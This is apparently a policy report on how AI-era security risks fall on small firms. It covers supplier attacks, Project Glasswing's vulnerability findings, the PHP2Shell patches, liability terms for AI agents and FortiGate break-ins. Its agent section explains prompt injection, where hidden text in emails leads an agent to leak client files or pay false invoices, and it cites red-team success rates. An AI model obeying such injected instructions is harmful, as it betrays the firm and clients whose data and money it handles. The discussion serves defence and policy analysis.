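Suppose a firm that manages its own IT has a probability *p* of a serious incident in a year. If it hires a supplier, it has a lower probability *q* of an incident that doesn't come through the supplier, plus a probability *r* that hackers use the supplier to attack every client. When these probabilities are small, hiring the supplier reduces the firm's risk if *q* + *r* < *p*.

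If *p* were 5%, *q* 2% and *r* 1% (invented values), 80 firms managing alone would have an average of four incidents a year. With a shared supplier they would average 2.4, made up of 1.6 separate incidents and 0.8 from attacks through the supplier. But the 0.8 comes from one year in a hundred in which all 80 firms are hit together.

A simultaneous attack is worse for each victim because the people who would normally repair the damage have 80 clients to help at once. After the Kaseya attack, Progressive Computing took 17 days to restore most of its clients' machines, with help from volunteers at other providers. The median small firm in JPMorganChase's data could last about that long with no income. Few firms would lose all their income in such an attack, but a longer repair could exhaust the reserves of those that did.

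AI could change this comparison in either direction. If it makes direct attacks on small firms cheaper, *p* rises and a supplier is worth more. If agents become good at finding weak points in suppliers' systems, as the FBI's findings suggest, *r* also rises. The evidence so far is too limited to show which effect is larger.

### Who could have prevented it, and who cleaned up

The ConnectWise attack fits the idea of a least-cost avoider better than payment fraud does, because the client could do almost nothing to prevent it. In payment fraud, both the bank and the bookkeeper can take useful precautions. Here, ConnectWise could protect thousands of tenants by securing one credential. ConnectWise or Microsoft could also have refused the credential when it came from an unfamiliar address, which would have blocked the sign-ins that Huntress recorded. The managed service providers could have helped,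 though less, by removing applications that clients no longer used. Progressive Computing now audits the applications in every tenant it manages, which Cioffi says is a lot of work.

The providers had to do much of the clean-up. *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026) reports that each had to reapprove the restored backup service in every client's tenant, which took five to ten minutes per client. For a provider with 80 such clients, that is 7 to 13 hours. Searching for accounts, credentials and mail-forwarding rules that an intruder might have left takes much longer, and Cioffi expected that the full effect would not be known for weeks or months. If the search shows that data was stolen, some clients will also have to notify their own customers.

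### The law on IT suppliers

The European Union regulates managed service providers under NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states implement through national laws. It applies to providers with at least 50 staff, or with both annual turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. Governments can include smaller providers whose failure would be especially harmful. A provider must manage its security risks, including those from its own suppliers. It must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. Where appropriate, it must also tell the customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

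Britain's current regulations, which date from 2018, cover cloud services but not managed service providers as such. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add them. The version introduced in November 2025 used the same size test as NIS2 and would let regulators designate smaller suppliers as critical. The bill returns to the House of Lords on December 7, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Suppliers would again have to report to the regulator within 24 and 72 hours. After the full report, they would have to identify and inform the customers likely to have suffered harm. In October the government also proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, though later rules would set the details.

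Reporting duties would have done little to stop the ConnectWise attack. The hackers tried the client tenants in a little over two hours, and one takeover took five minutes. ConnectWise published its first advisory on October 16, sooner than a 72-hour deadline would have required. Prompt notice helps more with the clean-up, because a client that knows about an intrusion can look for what the intruder left behind.

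Even then the notice might not reach a small firm. ConnectWise would inform its customers, the managed service providers, but a provider with 12 staff would ordinarily have no duty under either law to pass the message on. Data protection law partly makes up for this, since both the EU and British versions require a company of any size that handles personal data for a client to tell the client about a breach without undue delay. But the company must first know that a breach occurred, which is difficult when some kinds of access leave no record.

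Clients may also distrust a genuine warning, since a message asking them to change a password looks much like phishing. In a survey for Exclaimer, a company that sells email tools, 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was real. A provider can reduce this distrust by agreeing with clients beforehand how it will contact them in an emergency.

Staff numbers are a poor measure of the harm a supplier can cause. A provider with 12 staff may hold administrator access to 80 firms, while one with 60 may serve only a few large companies that have their own security teams. A threshold based on the number of client organizations would match the risk better, but small providers would pass the added costs on to their clients, and a firm that could no longer afford a provider would have to manage its own IT again. Putting the strictest duties on the few companies whose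 software thousands of providers share would avoid most of that cost. Contract and liability law determine whether clients can recover their losses from those companies.

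## Project Glasswing and the PHP flaws: who must install the fixes

Client firms could have taken no precaution against the ConnectWise attack, but when a flaw is in software that a firm runs itself, the firm can install the vendor's patch. AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them, and two events in 2026 show who gets the extra work. In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations a model that was unusually good at finding flaws. In October, an AI-assisted discovery forced the owners of most of the world's websites to update in a hurry.

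### Giving defenders the model first

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

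Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might not be careful about who used them. So it gave defenders access first, to let them fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. On April 7 it named 11 partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

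About 150 more partners joined in June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The test for choosing them was whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A dental practice would not pass that test, but a tiny team that maintains a widely used program might.

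Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. The people who look after it, called maintainers, are often volunteers. Anthropic gave $4 million to organizations that support maintainers: $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which partners and maintainers with access could spend on scanning.

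Small organizations were meant to benefit indirectly, through safer products and through lessons Anthropic promised to share with the industry. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. A charity's office manager would not qualify, but a managed service provider with a security team might, and could then use the models on behalf of its clients.

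A head start helps only if fixes reach users before it ends. At the time, Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Verizon found that the median organization took 43 days to deal fully with a flaw that attackers were known to exploit. Those periods total 133 days, so a six-month lead would leave about seven weeks to find the flaw and confirm it was real. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That same month, it released a comparable model of its own to the public, with safeguards against misuse.

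### What the ledger counts

By June, verifying, reporting and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic's online dashboard (2026) shows how far work on the open-source findings had progressed by November 2.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
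| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the published finding is the one Anthropic recorded, but not to judge whether the flaw is serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this kind of secrecy in June, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

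The security company VulnCheck judged the November ledger more harshly. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The other entries were 193 flaws not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September.

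The figures of 217 and 629 both come from Anthropic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since released a patch for, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 includes only the entries with the status "fixed." The larger number is the better measure of repair. It is 12% of the flaws reported, up from 6% in May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

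Even 12% may make the maintainers look slower than they are. In early September the ledger listed 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). More than half of the 4,866 therefore joined that list within the last two months, and many maintainers were still within their 90 days. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products, which may be most of what small firms use. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells data on software flaws.

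VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic offers free scans to projects that accept such findings (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026), because its own reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by October.

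The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, have published their assessments of these reports. They rejected 19 of the 34, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may find more that is worth fixing, but its maintainers still had to read all 34. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search in which somebody checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. He has an interest in that comparison, but it suggests that checking findings before reporting them makes repairs more likely.

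*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it. For flaws reported from January 2027 onward, they will have 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for three months. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, and will suggest a patch where it can.

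The new policy also gives users less time to install a patch before Anthropic shares full technical details. Anthropic used to wait 45 days after a patch came out, and will now wait 30. The new delay is shorter than the 43 days that Verizon's median organization needed, which the old delay just covered. For serious flaws that are already past the 90-day deadline, Anthropic is giving maintainers 30 more days and will then publish its reports. If a program still has no patch by then, its users can only switch it off, find a workaround or accept the risk.

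### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages, and an estimated 70% of websites run on it. WordPress, which many small organizations use for their sites, is written in PHP.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers saw no way to exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif found a way with help from AI. The discovery followed audits using models from OpenAI and Google, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026). Old lists of minor bugs may also need another look, now that AI has helped exploit bugs that seemed harmless.

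Security researchers named the two flaws PHP2Shell. In *php2shell*, the developer Eser Deniz (2026) describes how they work. If a request runs out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP may keep half-finished data and use it later. A badly timed error can also leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request. An attacker can use either flaw to run their own program on the server without a password. On one common type of server, the out-of-memory flaw works with the default settings before any of the website's own code runs, so a site's owner could not have prevented it by building the site more carefully.

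The researchers and PHP's maintainers had agreed to keep the details private until patches were ready, but a post on the discussion site Hacker News revealed them on October 20. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) says the leak turned a routine patch into a scramble. The official advice was to take websites offline and wait. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

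Emergency patches came out the next day. A firm with the median revenue JPMorganChase reported, selling everything through its website, would have lost about $343 in sales from a day offline. That loss is small compared with the cost of a break-in, but the owner had to hear the advice to go offline and know how to follow it.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws almost at once. By the morning of October 26, decoy servers run by a Dutch research group had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses had moved on from probing to sending harmful code, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on his decoys. He had set them up to make the attack easy, so the break-ins proved that it could work but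 didn't show whether it would work on an ordinary website.

That afternoon there were still no public reports of successful attacks on real organizations. Unit 42 had withdrawn an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The security company Trail of Bits said it had a method that worked against ordinary server settings, but kept it private.

Later accounts don't all agree. On October 30, Whittaker wrote that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described a new exploit that "ravages servers," without giving a number of victims. In December, Irei asked whether the industry had overreacted, which would be an odd question after widespread damage. The attack may have been too unreliable to use in bulk, or enough servers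 may have received the patch in time. Both explanations fit the evidence, but only the second would show that the emergency response worked.

One update was not enough. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another PHP flaw became public on October 26 with no emergency patch. Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a further flaw reopened the same route of attack in November.

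### How quickly small sites got the patch

Most small organizations rent space on a hosting company's servers, and the host decides which version of PHP those servers run. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that one host, Reclaim Hosting, patched all its shared and managed servers within a day and saw no sign of an attack. Customers on those servers didn't have to do anything, but customers who ran their own sites on the company's cloud service had to install the new version themselves.

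Sites running older versions of PHP were harder to fix. The maintainers released ready-made patches only for PHP 8.2 and later. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, they published limited source-code fixes, which someone with the right skills had to build and install. Reclaim upgraded its managed sites from the older versions to 8.2. Such an upgrade can break an old website, and a charity whose volunteer web designer left years ago may have to pay someone to repair it.

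Many small organizations leave installing fixes to a web agency, but the agency may not control the servers. *Firefighting PHP2Shell for Agencies at Scale* (Taylor, 2026) describes agencies with clients spread over many hosts, which had to find out which sites were still vulnerable and then chase each one's host. Deniz's team secured more than 300 sites in 24 hours because it already had a list of what each one ran and software to update them automatically.

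There seems to be no count of how many websites had installed the patch, and making one would be difficult. In *PHP2Shell*, sonic0002 (2026) warns that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of the Linux operating system, still reports PHP's old version number. A survey from outside would therefore count many patched servers as vulnerable, and a site's owner could make the same mistake. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a host that took three weeks to install the patch is unlikely to write about it.

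### More flaws, slower patching

By mid-November, the public catalog listed more than 100,000 new flaws for 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), more than in any previous full year.

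Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share has held steady while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from at most about 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November, or roughly 30 a week. Any one firm uses only a small part of the affected software, but it has to know which part.

Patching had slowed before this surge. Verizon found that in 2025 organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix. The attacks on N-able's customers in August showed again that publishing a patch doesn't ensure that it gets installed.

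Exploited flaws have also become the most common way into an organization, starting 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Among small and medium-sized businesses, they started 26% of breaches, twice the 13% that began with stolen passwords. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so they are only a baseline for judging Glasswing's effect.

### One technician's week

Suppose a firm with 25 computers employs a technician for eight hours a week. Each computer needs four updates a week, and each update takes five minutes to install and check. The firm also has a website, a firewall and a backup device. Each needs an update every two weeks, which takes 40 minutes because it interrupts everybody's work. Reading security notices takes half an hour.

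If the computers update automatically, two of the 100 installations fail and take 20 minutes each to fix. The hosting company updates the website, and the technician still updates the firewall and the backup device by hand. All these figures are invented.

| Weekly work | By hand | With automatic updates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 computers | 500 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Website, firewall and backup device | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
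| Security notices | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 9 h 50 min | 1 h 50 min |
| Total if all the work rises by 50% | 14 h 45 min | 2 h 45 min |

Installing the fixes by hand already takes more than the technician's eight hours a week, even with no other work to do. If the work rises by half, as the number of exploited flaws did for the median organization in Verizon's data, the technician falls behind by 6 hours 45 minutes a week. After three months the backlog would be about 88 hours, or 11 weeks' work. With automatic updates, the same rise adds less than an hour of work a week.

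The work of installing fixes may grow more slowly than the number of flaws, because one update can fix hundreds of them. In October, for example, a Microsoft customer didn't have to install 1,400 separate patches. Urgent fixes are harder to handle. The PHP patches came out on a Wednesday, so a technician who worked only on Tuesdays would have installed them six days later, after attackers had sent tens of thousands of requests.

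A faulty automatic update can reach every computer before anybody has tested it. A large company can try each update on a few machines first, but a firm with nobody to do such tests gains little by delaying updates.

### A head start for large firms, or repair at the source?

Glasswing's critics can point out that the first partners included some of the world's richest companies, most of which already had large security teams. Many had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and Anthropic paid for much of the use. Small firms got no early warning, and then had more patches to install and a greater risk if they were slow. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed.

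But those rich companies also make the phones, browsers, operating systems and cloud services that small firms use. A charity with four staff receives the same patch from Apple as a bank does, and it may have nothing to install when Amazon repairs a flaw in its own cloud systems. An eight-person firm with no programmer could have done little with Mythos Preview, whereas criminals could have done a great deal. The flaws also existed before the model found them, and if Anthropic is right about rediscovery, someone else's model would soon have found many of them.

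The argument for fixing flaws at the source is convincing for cloud services and products that update themselves, but weak for a server that a firm manages itself, a firewall that nobody has logged into since it was installed, or a website on PHP 7.4. For those, finding flaws faster means more work for the owner, and more danger if the owner doesn't do it. Whether small organizations benefit overall depends on how much of their software is of each kind, which none of these sources measures.

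Records of how quickly organizations of different sizes installed patches before and after April 2026 would help settle the matter. Companies such as Microsoft may already have much of this information. If small firms have fallen further behind large ones, that supports the critics, and the gap should be widest for products that don't update themselves. Verizon's next report could also show whether exploited flaws start more than 26% of breaches at smaller firms. A rise would not prove that Glasswing was to blame, because attackers' own AI improved over the same months.

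A fairer test would compare software that Glasswing partners scanned with similar software they did not. Criminals can use the same tools against both, so if repair at the source works, attacks through the scanned software should fall relative to the rest, at small firms as well as large ones. So far VulnCheck has found attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 cataloged flaws it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%, about a third of the usual rate. Early repair could explain the low rate, but so could a search that mostly found flaws attackers had no use for.

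## A small firm that uses an AI agent: what the contract and the law leave to it

The main weakness of AI agents is that an attacker can misdirect them with text alone. Unlike a flaw in a web server, this weakness cannot yet be patched. The firm that suffers the harm also chose the agent and gave it access.

The example here is an invented accounting practice in Ireland with 12 staff, none of whom works in IT. It connects an AI agent to its shared mailbox and client files. The agent reads about 200 emails from outside the firm each working day, or about 50,000 a year. It files the attachments, drafts replies and enters suppliers' invoices for payment.

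Few firms have prepared for this. DSIT found that 31% of British firms were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all firms, had practices to manage its security risks. The 24% may understate how careful actual users are, because firms that were only considering AI had little reason to prepare yet. But even if every firm with such practices was among the 21% of all firms that had already adopted AI, about two-thirds of adopters had none.

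### Instructions hidden in an email

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. It is trained to follow the user's instructions and treat everything else as material, but nothing in the text reliably marks which is which. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in the material, perhaps as white letters on a white background. If the model mistakes them for part of its task, the agent carries them out with whatever access the firm has given it.

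This attack can work without anyone in the office opening the message, whereas a phishing email has to persuade a person. The attacker also needs no password. The attack can steal client files only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can open the files and can send something out. An agent that lacks any one of these abilities can still make mistakes, but an attacker can't use it this way to get a client's tax return.

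### What a small failure rate means over a year

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the model resisted 99.79% of injected instructions in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

These rates are per attack, and most emails contain no attack. The number of attacks among the practice's 50,000 emails is unknown, so the table uses three possible values. If there are *n* attacks a year and each succeeds with probability *f* (the failure rate), independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

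| Emails carrying an attack | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one success at 3.77% | At 0.21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 85% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | Over 99.9% | 65% |

The better model makes a large difference in the first two rows, but in the last row the practice would probably still suffer a successful attack within the year.

Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% before the tenth attempt. Some tasks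 must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and the table probably overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying variations on one idea.

A criminal who sent one malicious email to each of 10,000 such practices would succeed at 21 of them on average. But if the practices use the same agent in the same way, the email is more likely to either fail at nearly all of them or succeed at a great many.

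OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, test GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% rate is far higher than 0.21%, partly because the attacker could retry and partly because the attacks had already been proven. The practice can't tell which figure is closer to its own risk, since neither test used its mailbox or its accounting software.

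Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

### What the practice agrees to

The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic divide responsibility in much the same way. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the customer responsible for the actions an agent takes, the content it shares and any payments it makes. The customer must set limits on the agent, review what it does and raise any wrong payment with the bank. Customers connect to other companies' applications at their own risk, and OpenAI warns them not to do so unless they trust the application and have read its terms and privacy policy.

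Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether an output is suitable and when a person should review it. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that other companies supply through its service.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Service will broadly match its documentation | None ("as is") |
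| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Exceptions to the limit | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities, unpaid fees | Indemnities |
| Liability for test versions | None | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| Claims by others that the provider will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

The OpenAI column follows the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same exceptions to the limit in the version dated January 1, 2026. Anthropic's lower limit for test versions comes from its *Service Specific Terms*. This lower limit matters because new agent features are often first released as test versions.

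Suppose the practice pays $30 per person per month, or $4,320 a year, and the agent pays a false invoice for $60,000. The limit would cover 7% of the loss. A company paying the same price for 1,000 staff would have a limit of $360,000, enough to cover the whole loss. The practice can't recover even the $4,320 unless the provider has broken a promise or a legal duty, and the terms contain few promises. Both contracts also rule out most claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits.

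An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that somebody else brings. The provider might have to pay if a publisher sued the practice because text from the agent infringed the publisher's copyright, but it would not have to pay if a client sued because the agent had leaked a tax return. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs lists its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans and customers who build on its models, but not ChatGPT Business, the plan a firm of 12 would be most likely to buy.

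In return, the practice must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to content the practice supplies or generates, and Anthropic against claims related to data the practice supplies. Neither contract limits the amount, so if a client objected to having their files uploaded and sued the provider, it could cost the practice far more than a year's fees.

Other clauses burden small customers more than large ones. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. For certain models, it may keep and review a customer's inputs and outputs for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain them. An accountant would have to reconcile this with their duty of confidentiality. Courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the drafter. The practice would therefore lose that advantage, even though it had no part in the wording.

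The providers do accept some duties. OpenAI promises to follow its own listed security measures and will send a customer its auditor's report once a year on request. If it fails to follow those measures, the customer can also claim indirect losses, though still only up to the limit. The promise covers only OpenAI's own security, which usually would not have failed in an attack through the practice's mailbox.

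### Following the advice with 12 people

The usual advice to users of agents is to limit their permissions, review their actions and keep records. Limiting permissions is the most practical for a small firm. The firm can let the agent draft emails but not send them, and open only the folders it needs. The idea is familiar, since 73% of British businesses already restrict administrator rights. But the agent saves less time if a person has to send each email.

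Review takes longer. If the agent drafts 80 replies a day and an accountant spends one minute checking each, the checks take 80 minutes a day, or about 333 hours a year, which is nearly nine working weeks. If each draft had saved two minutes, the checks would use up half the saving. Most offices would soon approve drafts without reading them. It is more realistic to check only payments, new recipients and outgoing files, which might mean ten items a day at two minutes each, or 20 minutes.

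A provider can build such a step into the product. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy's effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Unwanted outcome in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | With policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | With policy |
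|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the percentages are not error rates for an ordinary office. The tests still show that a policy the provider writes once and applies to every customer can prevent many of the mistakes that each customer's staff would otherwise have to catch. However, the policy did not reduce data leaks by GPT-6 Astra. That gives an accounting practice a reason to block the agent from sending files instead of relying on it to ask first.

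After something has gone wrong, records help a firm tell clients and insurers which files left the office. OpenAI's terms mention access to usage logs for administrators of the Enterprise plan, but not the Business plan. Where logs exist, somebody has to read them, and only 30% of British businesses monitor what their users do, a task that now includes monitoring agents. Only 25% have a formal plan for responding to incidents, so fewer still could act quickly on an alarming entry.

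Staff may also connect agents the practice doesn't know about. If an employee opens an individual account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's enterprise account, and the administrator of that enterprise account may then be able to monitor it. A practice without an enterprise account would have no way to see what the employee had connected.

The practice could pay its IT supplier to set up the permissions and check the logs. This is probably the best option for a firm with no specialist, but it would be an extra cost on top of the price of the agent.

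### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives separate duties to companies that make a general-purpose model, those that provide an AI system built on it, and those that deploy the system in their work. One company can fill several roles. When OpenAI sells an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, it is both the model provider and the system provider, and the small firm that uses the agent is the deployer.

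Model providers must document their models and tell companies that build systems on them what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They don't entitle a firm that only uses an AI system to the technical documentation, which goes to companies that build systems and, on request, to regulators.

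The Act's detailed rules for AI systems apply mainly to high-risk uses, such as hiring and judging who qualifies for credit. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it resistant to manipulation and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents.

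Sorting an accountant's email is not on the high-risk list, so the provision that comes closest to requiring protection from prompt injection doesn't cover the practice's agent. The division of responsibility therefore depends largely on the contract.

The practice could still take on much heavier duties by accident. If it told its general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it would be using the system for a high-risk purpose that the provider may not have intended. A deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider under the Act and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with information and technical access, but not if it had clearly ruled out such a use.

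Those high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses on the high-risk list. Since February 2025 the Act has also required deployers to see that their staff understand AI well enough for the work they do with it. The Commission proposed replacing that with a duty on governments to encourage staff training in AI.

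Relief for small firms goes mostly to those that develop AI, which can use simpler documentation and get priority in official schemes for testing new systems under supervision. A small deployer has no general exemption from the high-risk duties, but its maximum fine is lower. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. With a turnover of €1.2 million, the practice could be fined at most €36,000 for such a breach.

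### Who can prevent what

The case for leaving so much to the customer is that only the customer knows how it uses the agent. The same model may plan a holiday for one user and prepare payroll for another. OpenAI can't know which of the practice's folders hold tax returns, whether a payment of $60,000 is normal, or which supplier changed banks last month. A provider that had to pay for all its customers' bad decisions would charge careful firms more to cover losses caused by careless ones, and might refuse to connect agents to anything valuable.

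This argument is good for permissions and payments but much weaker for prompt injection. The practice can't examine or retrain the model, or run thousands of test attacks, however careful its office manager is. OpenAI cut the failure rate in its own tests 18-fold through training, and every customer got the improvement without doing any work.

The provider can lower the chance that a hidden instruction works, and the practice can limit the damage if it does, so neither is the least-cost avoider for the whole problem. A rule that puts the entire loss on one of them therefore gives the other too little reason to act.

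The contracts come close to such a rule, yet providers do spend money on precautions. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever an outside customer's agent uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Reputation and competition give it reasons to do so. But the customer's contract guarantees no particular level of resistance to prompt injection, so if a future model were less resistant, the practice would have little basis for a claim.

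### Which burdens have moved

The practice already had many of the responsibilities that the contracts leave to it. Accountants have always had to check a letter before it goes out, decide who may open a client's file and answer for an assistant's mistakes. Data protection law made them responsible for clients' personal information long before they used AI agents. Ordinary business software also comes with similar disclaimers and limits on liability.

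Supervising the software's own choices is a newer task. An accounting package doesn't email a file because a stranger asks it to in a message, so nobody had to watch for that. The practice now has to foresee what an agent might do with each permission and read the terms of every application it connects. It chose to take on this work in exchange for the time the agent saves, and it can reduce the work by restricting the agent to writing drafts.

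The contract shifts losses most clearly when the model follows a hidden instruction despite its training. Only the provider can make the model more resistant, but the practice bears nearly all of the loss. Liability law determines whether the practice could recover more by claiming compensation.

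## The FortiGate break-ins and the case for secure default settings

An accounting practice can set a strong password on its firewall, even though it can't retrain the AI model behind its agent. In early 2026 an attacker got into more than 600 firewalls, mostly by guessing passwords. The break-ins are a good test of safer default settings because the weaknesses were so ordinary that a manufacturer could have removed many of them before selling the product.

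### What the attacker did

Fortinet, an American company, makes FortiGate firewalls, which control what passes between an organization's network and the internet. An administrator changes the settings through a login page. Staff can also connect through the firewall from home using a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the office.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, got into devices in more than 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. Amazon's investigators learned a great deal about the campaign because the attacker had left plans, victims' details and code on a server that anyone could open.

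The attacker's software searched the internet for FortiGate login pages and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough to log in because these accounts had no second factor. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software, so installing every patch would not have kept the attacker out.

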